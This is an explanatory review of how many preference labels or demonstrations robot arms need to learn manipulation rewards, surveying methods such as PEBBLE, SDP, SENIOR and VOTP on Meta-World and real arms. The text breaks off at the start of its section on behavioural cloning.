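# Human Feedback Needed to Learn Robot Manipulation Rewards from Preferences and from Demonstrations

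## Preferences, demonstrations and how feedback is counted

In robot manipulation, a machine grips, pushes or carries objects, usually with a single arm. Programmers often find it hard to specify a good movement in code, so researchers let the robot learn it from people. A person can pick the better of two robot behaviours, or perform the task well while a computer records it. Both are human feedback, and the practical question is how much of each a robot needs to learn the task.

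*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that picks up a bag of chips. The arm learned from recordings of many operators, and it often squeezes the bag in the middle, which may crush the chips. The owner wants it to hold the bag by the edges. To teach this with preferences, the owner watches two videos of the arm lifting the bag, picks the better one, and goes on to the next pair. Each request to compare two videos is a *preference query*, and the owner's answer is a *preference label*. To teach it with demonstrations, the owner guides the arm, by remote control or by hand, to lift the bag by the edges several times while a computer records.

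### Policies, trajectories and rewards

A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Formally, it is a probability distribution over actions for each state, where a state describes the arm and the objects around it. Running the policy for one attempt produces a *trajectory*, the full recording of states and actions. A *segment* is a short clip from a trajectory.

A *reward* is a number that scores each step. In *reinforcement learning* the robot tries things out, an algorithm adds up the rewards, and it then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. In the notation of McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

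$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

All of this assumes that someone can supply a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write that function. A programmer can write a rough version, but the robot may maximise it and ruin the egg. Christiano and colleagues instead fit a *reward model*, a neural network that scores behaviour, in an approach that later work calls *preference-based reinforcement learning*. Three processes run in parallel: the policy trains against the current reward model, a person compares pairs of segments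 of the policy's behaviour, and the computer refits the reward model to all the labels so far.

### How a label becomes a reward

The link between labels and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Let $R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of segment $\sigma$. The probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

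$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

Suppose the summed rewards are 3 and 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probability is $20.1/27.5$, or about 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. A larger difference means a firmer preference, so sums of 6 and 4 give 88%.

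Training uses the *cross-entropy loss*, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the answer that the person actually gave:

$$L = -\left[\, y \log P + (1-y)\log(1-P) \,\right],$$

with $y = 1$ if the person chose segment 1, $y = 0$ if they chose segment 2, and $y = 0.5$ for a tie. In the example, a person who picks segment 1 produces a loss of about 0.31, and one who picks segment 2 a loss of about 1.31. The correction to the gap between the two sums is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the other answer, 0.27 in the one case and 0.73 in the other. So a surprising label moves the reward model almost three times as far.

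People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the answer is random, which would lower the 73% to about 71%. A bigger limitation is that the label applies to the whole clip and does not mark when one clip became better than the other. The reward model has to infer this from many comparisons, a problem known as *credit assignment*.

### What "unlabelled" means

An *unlabelled demonstration* is a recorded expert performance with no explicit score, ranking or comparison attached. The word "unlabelled" is a little misleading, because somebody still performed the task on purpose and judged the result worth keeping.

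Some demonstrations lack the actions too. A video of the arm lifting the bag shows where the gripper went but not the commands that moved it. This limits the choice of *demonstration-based objective*, or training target. Training the robot to copy the expert's actions requires a record of them, but images alone are enough to reward it for reaching states like the expert's, or for getting further through the task as judged by the order of frames. Researchers can also fit a reward function to demonstrations and then correct it with preference labels. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) does this with 50 demonstrations per task when the robot reads object positions directly and 100 when it sees only images.

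The label "expert" can also be misleading. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) starts its real-robot tasks with demonstrations of mixed quality and strategy. Even a careful demonstrator can neglect something. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who teaches an arm to carry a mug of coffee and keeps it well away from the laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to people nearby. The recordings are therefore good evidence of how the arm should move around the laptop, but poor evidence of how it should move around people.

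### Four quantities under one name

Papers on robot learning use "sample efficiency" to describe savings in at least four different things. The figures in the table come from separate experiments and are not meant as a comparison. The human-time figure comes from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which introduced a preference-based method that many later papers build on.

| Quantity | One unit | Example |
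|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | One answer to one query | 700 from people on each simulated robotics task (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Demonstrations | One recorded performance | 148 for moving toast onto a plate (Torne and colleagues) |
| Human minutes | A person's working time | At most 60 per experiment with human trainers (Lee and colleagues) |
| Environment steps | One action by the robot, real or simulated | 5,000 between rounds of queries (Cao and colleagues) |

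The number of labels and the number of environment steps are easy to confuse because experimenters often tie them together. Cao and colleagues describe the poor sample efficiency of preference learning as a need for costly human feedback, but they mainly compare success after a given number of environment steps. On their manipulation tasks, the robot receives 50 labels every 5,000 steps, so a method that learns in half the steps also needs half the labels. This would not necessarily follow with a different schedule.

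The *PEBBLE* experiments count human feedback separately from robot practice. The robot first explores for 10,000 steps with no human input, so that the clips it later shows are varied enough to be worth comparing. This exploration adds practice but requires no labels, so it improves *feedback efficiency*, which is performance per unit of human feedback, regardless of how much the robot practices. Practice takes computing time in a simulator and hours of operation on a real arm. Torne and colleagues reject the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of earlier preference work because it needs too much practice for a physical robot.

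Ratios can also be misleading. Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment, but that percentage would fall if the robot practised for longer on the same labels.

Papers can differ even in what they count as one preference. In the toast task, Torne and colleagues showed people 295 pairs of trajectories and asked about several qualities of each pair, such as speed and hygiene. They collected more than 1,477 labels, about five per pair. A paper could report this effort as 295 preferences or as more than 1,477, depending on whether it counts pairs or labels.

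The number of labels also doesn't show how much human time they took. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier studies but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories. By contrast, Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings of a real robot arm's behaviour.

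### Why a demonstration and a label are not equal units

One demonstration is not equivalent to one preference label, and the number of labels it can replace varies. Even if ten demonstrations replaced a thousand labels in one case, that ratio may not hold in another.

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the reward model can already predict the answer, about 0.84 bits at 73% confidence and about 0.08 bits at 99%. A demonstration records a whole route to the goal as a sequence of many states, often with an action at each one. Neighbouring frames are nearly alike, so the useful information is much smaller than the raw recording, but it can still show a robot that has never lifted the bag how to do so. A preference label can only compare behaviours that the robot has already produced.

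On the other hand, a label can clarify something that a demonstration leaves open. If the arm moves slowly in every recording, nobody can tell whether the owner cares about slowness or just happened to move that way. Comparing a slow lift with a fast one can help settle this directly. How useful a label is therefore depends heavily on the question. In the method of Merker and colleagues, which directs the person to the features that the demonstrations left unclear, a query yields no information if its two trajectories agree on those features.

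Preferences and demonstrations also require different amounts of effort. Merker and colleagues call preference queries a low-effort channel, because the robot produces the options and the person only picks one. Asking for another demonstration puts the burden back on someone who already struggled to attend to everything at once. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teaching a simulated racing car, evaluated with real users on human burden and computation as well as performance and safety. Human time is a fairer common measure than the number of queries or recordings, though measuring time still gives a minute from an untrained viewer the same weight as a minute from a skilled operator.

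### Meta-World and the simulated teacher

Many of the experiments in this field use *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, built to test whether robots could learn many skills at once. The arm opens doors and drawers, presses buttons, pushes pucks and inserts pegs. At each step the policy receives 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the objects and sometimes the goal, and returns a small movement of the gripper and a force for its fingers. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *PAWS* (2026), a preference-learning method, was tested on ten of its tasks.

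Every Meta-World task comes with a hand-written reward and a separate test of success, typically whether the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass. Yu and colleagues added the test because a reward total is hard to interpret. Reward totals are also hard to compare across papers, because Meta-World's maintainers at some point replaced the original rewards with new ones. For picking up and placing an object, the maximum reward per step fell from around 1,200 to 10. Success rates from different papers may not be comparable either, because they depend on which version of the rewards was used in training. When McLean and colleagues trained the same multi-task method on ten tasks with each version, it succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new.

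An experimenter can also hide the hand-written reward from the robot and have a program use it to answer the preference queries. The hidden reward is called the *true reward*, and the program a *simulated teacher*. The simplest simulated teacher adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. It answers immediately, however many queries it gets, so an experimenter can repeat a run ten times with thousands of labels. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on human preferences in robotics uses such a program in place of people, because people cost too much.

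Because a perfect teacher is unrealistic, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, defines several flawed ones. One samples its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and one gives the most weight to the end of the clip. Another skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, and another declares a tie when the clips' reward sums are close. The methods tested did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with wrong ones.

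All these simulated teachers share one true reward, but a real person may weigh several things at once. In the toast task of Torne and colleagues, one attempt may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People find it hard to say which is better overall, whereas a simulated teacher only has to compare two sums of reward. A count of simulated labels is therefore good evidence about how an algorithm uses answers, but much weaker evidence about how many answers a person would have to give.

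### Three meanings of success

A reward model can accurately predict which clip a person preferred in held-out pairs and still yield bad robot behaviour. Researchers call this *reward misidentification*. It can happen because a policy trained to maximise the reward model may reach behaviour unlike anything in the labelled clips, where the model's scores are wrong.

A robot can also *complete the task*, for example by taking the bag off the table or opening the drawer. Meta-World's success rate measures this.

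The robot can also do the task *as the person wants*, holding the bag by its edges and keeping the chips whole. In manipulation, this is what alignment with the intended task means, and a robot can complete a task without it. When Torne and colleagues trained robots to set a table using only success signals, they learned to put the items in the correct places but often dropped the plates. In a simpler case from the *PEBBLE* experiments, a simulated walking figure earned the maximum score under a hand-written reward while using only one leg.

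In a simulated experiment, the true reward defines the intended task, so there may be no difference between completing the task and doing it the way somebody wants. A 100% success rate in Meta-World shows that the object reached its goal, but not whether an owner would have liked how it got there. Measuring that requires either a true reward that includes the owner's wishes or an owner who looks at the result.

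Researchers disagree about how best to use a person's effort. Some argue that well-chosen queries and better use of the robot's own practice can reduce labelling enough to make preferences a practical way to teach manipulation. Others argue that unlabelled demonstrations already contain enough information about the task, so a person need not compare behaviours at all. A third group argues that the amount and source of the feedback matter less than the representation and the objective that researchers build from the feedback. The representation is the list of numbers into which a network turns each image or state before comparing behaviours.

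## The case for preference queries

People can often judge a movement that they could not demonstrate. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, Lee and colleagues taught a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of one jointed leg. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in that body, and a reward function for one is awkward to write, but 50 preference labels, each comparing a pair of one-second clips, were enough to teach it. A simulated four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg with 200 labels. The trainers were the authors themselves, not novices, but the judgements were simple.

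A person can demonstrate most manipulation tasks, but Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, note that demonstrations are expensive to collect and that the demonstrator's situation differs from the robot's. People also need practice to steer an arm by keyboard but almost none to choose between two videos.

Preference labels also help correct the robot's own mistakes. Demonstrations recorded in advance cannot cover every way in which a policy will go wrong. Preference queries use clips of the robot's own practice, so people can see new faults and penalise them in the next labels. Lee and colleagues' walking figure, which used only one leg under the hand-written reward, learned to walk on both from 200 human labels.

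A robot trained on preferences can also outperform its demonstrator. A robot that copies a person tends to repeat the person's errors, but a reward model ranks behaviours, and a policy that maximises it can do better than most of the clips used to train the model. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a keyboard to steer a real arm through repeated attempts to lift a banana, half of which failed. A policy trained to copy the recordings lifted the banana in 2 of 10 trials, while a policy trained on a reward model built from the same recordings and five human preference labels lifted it in 8 of 10. The comparison favours preferences a little, because copying works best when all the recordings succeed.

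The standard objection to preference queries is the number of labels they require. In 2021 the largest budget for a single Meta-World task was 50,000 labels, and by 2026 the smallest was 10. Most of the methods that reduced the number of labels add to *PEBBLE* or use it as their baseline.

### How PEBBLE works

In the exploration with which *PEBBLE* begins, the robot maximises an *intrinsic reward*, a score that the computer calculates from the states the robot has visited:

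$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert,$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest to the current state $s_t$ among all the states in the robot's memory. A gripper that hovers where it has often hovered before has close neighbours and earns little. One that reaches an unfamiliar corner of the table earns more.

The computer then chooses which pairs of segments to show. The ideal pair is the one whose answer would most improve the final policy, but finding it would mean retraining the robot for every possible answer. Lee and colleagues use substitutes that need less computation, based on an *ensemble* of three reward models trained side by side on the same labels. *Disagreement sampling* picks pairs on which the three predictions differ most, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. *Entropy sampling*, their default, picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. A pair that all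 three models put at exactly 50% has the highest possible entropy but no disagreement, so the two methods can pick different pairs. On the harder manipulation tasks, both generally did better than picking pairs at random, but on Drawer Close and Window Open the choice of method hardly mattered.

Each refit of the reward models changes the scores that the policy has learned to maximise. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with this problem by using *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from fresh practice and then discard it. These algorithms can handle a changing reward, but they need a lot of practice, which usually means more rounds of queries.

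Lee and colleagues instead use an *off-policy* algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, which stores every past step in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. One of its networks, the *critic*, estimates how much total reward will follow from an action. Scores from an older reward model would make these estimates inaccurate, so the computer rescores the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. A step that scored 0.2 in the first round may score 0.7 in the tenth, and the robot can learn from it again without repeating the movement or needing more human feedback. In a test on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels, rescoring improved performance considerably, and the initial exploration improved it further.

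Lee and colleagues tested six Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. They tried budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open and Button Press, and budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 for Sweep Into and Drawer Open. On all six tasks, *PEBBLE* matched the success rate of Soft Actor-Critic trained directly on the true reward. It also beat an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method that received at least as many labels.

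This is good evidence that comparisons can replace a hand-written reward in manipulation, at least when the answers are always right. But a budget of 50,000 answers would take one person about 70 hours at five seconds an answer.

### Pretraining on other tasks

A reward model for opening a door has a lot in common with one for opening a window or a drawer. The gripper should approach the handle, take hold of it and move it the right way. *PEBBLE* learns all of this from scratch for each task. Hejna and Sadigh therefore train the reward model on older tasks first, using *model-agnostic meta-learning*, a procedure that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. The update is

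$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the weights, $D_i$ for the preference labels from old task $i$, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for step sizes. The inner expression takes one training step on task $i$. The outer one measures the loss after that step and adjusts the starting weights to reduce it. Ordinary pretraining would reduce the loss before the step, which produces a compromise between the old tasks but not necessarily a good place to start a new one.

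When labels for a new task arrive, the method resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and refits it to all labels collected so far. A version that skipped the reset and kept training from its latest weights usually beat *PEBBLE* but did worse than the full method.

With a simulated teacher, Hejna and Sadigh used 200 labels each for Window Close and Door Close, 500 each for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into. Their method matched training on the true reward on every task except Button Press. Only three of these tasks had appeared in the *PEBBLE* experiments, so they ran *PEBBLE* themselves with 20 times as many labels, and their method did about as well or better. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, halving the number of labels barely changed the result.

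The saving depends on a large amount of earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 simulated labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels in total. Their six new tasks then needed 4,900 labels instead of 98,000, a saving of about 93,000. If people had answered the pretraining queries, the method would have reduced the total number of human labels only after almost a hundred new tasks. A simulated teacher answered them instead, but it relied on true rewards that somebody had written, and avoiding that work was a main reason for using preferences. For old tasks that have a trained policy but no reward, Hejna and Sadigh suggest treating the policy's behaviour as better, for its own task, than the behaviour of policies for other tasks.

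Hejna and Sadigh also doubt that pretraining would help with a task very unlike the old ones, and they expect that starting fresh would work better there. On a real Franka Panda arm, with labels and training both in simulation, the method came closer to an unseen goal than *PEBBLE* did in every test. When the arm only had to reach a point, it stopped about 6 centimetres away on average, against 10 to 13 for *PEBBLE*, but this was still outside their 2.5-centimetre threshold for success.

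They left out *PEBBLE*'s initial exploration because it made little difference on Meta-World. They reason that a walking robot can quickly sample most of what its body can do, while an arm has to reach one particular handle before anything interesting happens. The benefit that Lee and colleagues measured on a four-legged robot may therefore be a poor guide to manipulation.

### Labelling bad data in bulk

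An arm that moves at random almost never opens a drawer. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) uses this fact in a method called sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP). SDP records 50,000 steps of random movement, gives every step the lowest possible reward, usually zero, and trains the reward model to predict that score. It then puts the same steps in the replay buffer and lets the robot practise briefly, so that the robot's behaviour has changed before the teacher sees the first queries. Without SDP, the teacher would use the early labels to confirm that random movement is bad.

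In effect, SDP applies one human judgement, that the recordings are poor, to 50,000 steps at once. The scores are slightly wrong because random movement sometimes earns a little true reward. These errors do limited harm as long as the computer rescores the steps when the reward model improves. When Muslimani and Taylor froze the scores at zero in a walking task, performance got worse.

The experiments added SDP to *PEBBLE* and to three of its descendants, RUNE, SURF and MRN. RUNE adds a reward bonus for states on which the ensemble disagrees. SURF adds machine-made labels for pairs whose preference the reward model already predicts with high confidence. MRN also tunes the reward model according to how well the critic predicts the preferences. Across nine simulated tasks, five of them in Meta-World, SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of 36 comparisons and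 never made either significantly worse. The methods without SDP had the same random recordings to learn from, so the extra data alone does not explain the difference.

Some of the gains are large. With 1,000 labels on Drawer Open, the average success rate rose from 4% to 36% for PEBBLE and from 20% to 80% for SURF. With 7,500 labels on Hammer, PEBBLE rose from 10% to 66%. On Door Lock, PEBBLE rose from 38% to 80%, but the averages for RUNE and SURF fell, though not significantly. Each average comes from only five runs, which varied a lot.

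SDP works only if the data shows poor behaviour. It failed when Muslimani and Taylor used recordings of a fully trained policy in a running task, as one would expect, because SDP trains the reward model to treat the recorded behaviour as worthless. The recordings can come from a related task, however. Recordings of a half-trained drawer-opening policy helped with learning to open a door about as much as recordings of random movement at the door did.

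In a simulator, this data takes little time or effort to collect. On a real arm that takes ten commands a second, like Luu and colleagues' arm, 50,000 random steps would take nearly an hour and a half, and the random movements could break things nearby. Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with 16 human participants, and it beat PEBBLE with 40 to 48 labels, but the tasks were swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, not manipulation. They also surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors.

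### Better questions and better practice

Choosing queries by uncertainty favors pairs of clips that the reward models can't tell apart, and often a person can't either. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects pairs by how the gripper moves. It estimates how densely the gripper's positions cluster within each clip and discards pairs with dense clusters, because these mean the arm hardly moved. From the pairs with plenty of motion, it picks those in which the gripper travels in a clearly different direction in each clip. For example, one clip might show the gripper heading for an apple and the other show it heading away.

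*SENIOR* also changes what the robot practises. For each gripper position $p$, the computer calculates

$$g(p) = \frac{f_{\text{pref}}(p)}{f_{\text{visit}}(p)},$$

where $f_{\text{pref}}$ is the density of such positions in the preference data and $f_{\text{visit}}$ their density in the robot's practice. If a place near the door lock is three times as common in the preference data as in practice, $g$ is 3 there. The computer rescales this number to lie between 0 and 1 and adds it to the learned reward, with a weight that shrinks over time. *PEBBLE* rewards the robot for going anywhere new, while *SENIOR* rewards it for going to neglected places that matter to the task. After 200,000 steps of the Door Lock task, the robot was concentrating on the area around the lock. Under RUNE it showed no such focus.

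Ni and colleagues limited a simulated teacher to 250 labels on four Meta-World tasks and 1,000 on two others. After a million steps of practice, adding *SENIOR* to *PEBBLE* raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, and adding it to MRN raised it from 54% to 97%. They report at least a fourfold improvement in feedback efficiency, based on varying the number of labels on two tasks, Door Lock and Window Open. On Door Lock, *SENIOR* with MRN came close to 100% success with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000.

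The experiment does not test one of the method's main attractions, which is that it shows people pairs they can readily tell apart, because every pair is equally easy for a simulated teacher. The measured gain must therefore come from more informative clips and better-directed practice. The advantage could be larger with human teachers, who should make fewer mistakes on clearer pairs.

*SENIOR* uses no extra recordings or earlier tasks, but it relies on the assumption that large, distinct gripper movements are the ones worth asking about. This assumption suits tasks with doors and windows, but it would probably work poorly for a task like holding a full cup level, where a good clip and a bad one may differ only by a slight tilt.

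Ni and colleagues also adapted four tasks to match a real UR5 arm, retrained the policies in simulation and ran the best policy from each method 20 times on the arm. With *SENIOR*, the arm opened a door in 85% of trials and closed a box in 60%, compared with 50% and 10% with *PEBBLE*. In simulation, the two methods had performed almost equally well on the door task, at 100% and 95%. The *SENIOR* policies seem to cope better with noisy cameras, although a program generated the preference labels.

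### Labels copied by matching videos

The methods that need the fewest human labels use them to label many more pairs automatically. SURF does this with the reward model's own predictions, which is risky when there are few human labels, because a model that starts out wrong then trains on its own wrong labels. Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, gets its extra labels using a network trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities, not on footage of the robot. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips of similar movements get similar lists.

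VOTP matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones by *optimal transport*, a technique for pairing two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Each clip in one collection has an equal amount of weight to distribute, and each clip in the other must receive an equal share. Matching similar clips keeps the total difference low, so most of the weight goes to close matches.

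Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the computer must label new clips C and D. A and B each hold half of the sand. The most efficient plan moves 0.4 from A to C and 0.1 from A to D, and 0.1 from B to C and 0.4 from B to D. The evidence that C resembles A and D resembles B is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and the evidence for the reverse is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Dividing the difference, 0.15, by the largest difference possible with these piles, 0.25, gives a normalised score of 0.6 in favour of C. With more labels, the computer adds up such differences over all the labelled pairs. It keeps the new label, called a *pseudo-label*, only if the score passes a threshold, which Luu and colleagues set between 0.35 and 0.45 on Meta-World. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable labels.

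The robot here learns its policy through *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings instead of the robot's own practice. With 10 labels from a simulated teacher and up to 50,000 pseudo-labelled pairs per task, success averaged 68% over four Meta-World tasks, compared with 31% with the 10 labels alone and 71% with the true reward. Luu and colleagues estimate that without pseudo-labels the same approach needs around 1,000 labels on Meta-World to match the true reward.

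It is less clear how much of this is due to the video network. LiRE, an earlier method that arranges the labelled clips in a ranked list and needs no video network, averaged 64% in the same test. VOTP did much better than LiRE on Plate Slide (58% against 38%) but slightly worse on Sweep Into.

On the real arm, Luu and colleagues used 5 human labels for lifting the banana and 10 for opening a drawer. VOTP succeeded in 80% of the banana trials and 70% of the drawer trials, compared with 50% on both tasks for the same method without pseudo-labels. With ten trials per task, VOTP had three more successes on the first task and two more on the second, differences that could easily be due to chance.

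Those tasks also needed 2,000 and 3,000 unlabelled pairs of clips, which came from about 50 attempts at each task by a person steering the arm. Many demonstration-based methods require no more attempts than that, although the attempts here could be worse, since half of them failed. This weakens the claim that judging clips replaces performing the task, because a person did both in this experiment and the performing almost certainly took longer.

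### Labels from vision-language models

A machine can also answer the queries directly. *Vision-language models* relate pictures to text, and the simpler ones turn an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, or vectors, that point in similar directions when the sentence fits the image. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) scores every frame of each clip against a description such as "open the door", adds up the scores, and labels the clip with the higher total as better.

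These labels are easy to produce but noisy. When Ghosh and colleagues scored a recording of an expert opening a door, the score followed the progress of the task only loosely. Their method therefore sends some pairs to a person. For each pair, the computer calculates $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the current reward model gives to the machine's label. This measures how surprising the label is. At $p = 0.95$ the surprise is about 0.05, and the computer accepts the label. At $p = 0.02$ it is about 3.9, and the computer treats the label as wrong and reverses it. A person labels the pairs in between, such as one with $p = 0.4$ and a surprise of about 0.9, because neither model is much use there. The cut-offs shift during training. The method then uses the human answers to train both the reward model and two small layers added to the vision-language model.

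On five manipulation tasks, this required half as many human labels as earlier preference methods. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a further gain with a refined version called ROVED. It matched *PEBBLE* on Meta-World tasks with 50–80% fewer labels from the *oracle*, the paper's term for the person or system that gives the trusted answers. Reusing the adapted vision-language model on a related task raised the combined saving to 75–90%.

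In the 2024 method RL-VLM-F, a large vision-language model such as Gemini Pro replaces the human oracle and answers all the queries, so the method uses no human labels. Ghosh and colleagues consider the large model's answers accurate but slow and expensive, so they keep the small model for routine cases.

Using a vision-language model to compare clips reduces the number of labels a person has to give, but the person loses some control over what the robot learns. The model compares clips using a written task description, and "open the door" doesn't specify whether to open it gently. A longer description can cover only what its writer thought of beforehand, whereas a person watching clips can notice problems they didn't foresee. The filter does not fully solve this, because it sends a person only the pairs on which the vision-language model and the reward model disagree. If both rank a quick,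 violent pull on the handle above a gentle one, no person sees the pair.

### The budgets side by side

The table gives the number of teacher labels for each task, excluding pseudo-labels and pretraining. It shows the version of SDP built on *PEBBLE* and the version of *SENIOR* built on MRN.

| Method | Task | Labels | Source of labels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | Simulated teacher | Matched true reward |
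| PEBBLE | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | Simulated teacher | Matched true reward |
| Few-shot, Hejna and Sadigh | Window Close, Door Close | 200 | Simulated teacher | Matched true reward |
| Few-shot | Door Unlock | 500 | Simulated teacher | Matched true reward |
| Few-shot | Button Press | 500 | Simulated teacher | Below true reward |
| Few-shot | Drawer Open | 1,000 | Simulated teacher | Matched true reward |
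| Few-shot | Sweep Into | 2,500 | Simulated teacher | Matched true reward |
| SDP, Muslimani and Taylor | Window Open | 200 | Simulated teacher | 54% |
| SDP | Door Lock, Door Unlock | 500 | Simulated teacher | 80% on each |
| SDP | Drawer Open | 1,000 | Simulated teacher | 36% |
| SDP | Hammer | 7,500 | Simulated teacher | 66% |
| SENIOR, Ni and colleagues | Door Lock | 250 | Simulated teacher | 98% |
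| SENIOR | Window Close, Handle Press | 250 | Simulated teacher | 100% on each |
| SENIOR | Window Open | 250 | Simulated teacher | 90% |
| SENIOR | Door Open | 1,000 | Simulated teacher | 100% |
| SENIOR | Door Unlock | 1,000 | Simulated teacher | 96% |
| VOTP, Luu and colleagues | Door Open | 10 | Simulated teacher | 84% |
| VOTP | Drawer Open | 10 | Simulated teacher | 71% |
| VOTP | Plate Slide, Sweep Into | 10 | Simulated teacher | 58% on each |
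| VOTP, real arm | Lift Banana | 5 | A person | 80% |
| VOTP, real arm | Drawer Open | 10 | A person | 70% |

The fall is real but smaller than the table suggests, because the *PEBBLE* figures are the budgets that Lee and colleagues chose to test, not the fewest labels that would have worked. When Ni and colleagues ran *PEBBLE* on Door Lock with only 250 labels, it still succeeded 82% of the time, although on Window Open it succeeded only 20% of the time.

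The labels also cover different amounts of behaviour. Meta-World clips were 10 steps long in Lee and colleagues' study, 25 in Hejna and Sadigh's, 50 in Muslimani and Taylor's and in Ni and colleagues', and 64 in Luu and colleagues'. On Sweep Into, going from 50,000 labels to 2,500 cuts the number of answers twentyfold, but it cuts the amount of robot behaviour somebody would have to watch only eightfold. Hejna and Sadigh found that longer clips and more frequent reward updates together also improved *PEBBLE*, so part of the progress since 2021 may be due to better settings.

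Researchers can combine several of these methods. SDP and *SENIOR* both add to existing algorithms, and Luu and colleagues expect that better query selection would help VOTP as well. The savings are unlikely to multiply, though, because they overlap. A good selection rule would often have skipped the pairs that the video network can label with confidence, and a reward model pretrained on ten other tasks has probably already learned to assign low reward to random flailing.

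## The case for unlabelled demonstrations

In one Meta-World task, a robot arm has to pick up a ball and carry it to a hoop. In *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a robot on this task with a true reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot never learned the task because it never came across a success to learn from. When they replaced the true reward with one computed from two videos of an expert, the robot succeeded 94% of the time.

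Preference labels would have helped less at the start, because annotators would have had only failed attempts to compare. One recorded demonstration shows the grasp, the lift and the route to the hoop in the right order.

A person who records demonstrations is also done once the recording ends, whereas someone who answers preference queries has to stay available while the robot practises, because its behaviour keeps changing. Often somebody else has already made the recordings. Open X-Embodiment, for example, pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, covering 22 kinds of robot. If a reward model trained on such recordings works on a new task, the robot's owner only has to describe the task in a sentence.

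How well this works depends heavily on the objective that researchers build from the recordings. With two demonstrations per task, Fu and colleagues got average success rates between 2.5% and 61%.

### Copying the expert's actions

*Behavioural cloning* treats the recordings as worked examples and uses no reward. For every recorded state $s^e$, the policy $\pi$ outputs an action, and training reduces its squared distance from the expert's action $a^e$:

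$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a^e - \pi(s^e)\rVert^2.$$

If the expert moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left and the policy outputs 1.5, the loss for that step is 0.25. The robot does not have to move during training, so cloning takes few resources and can't break anything.

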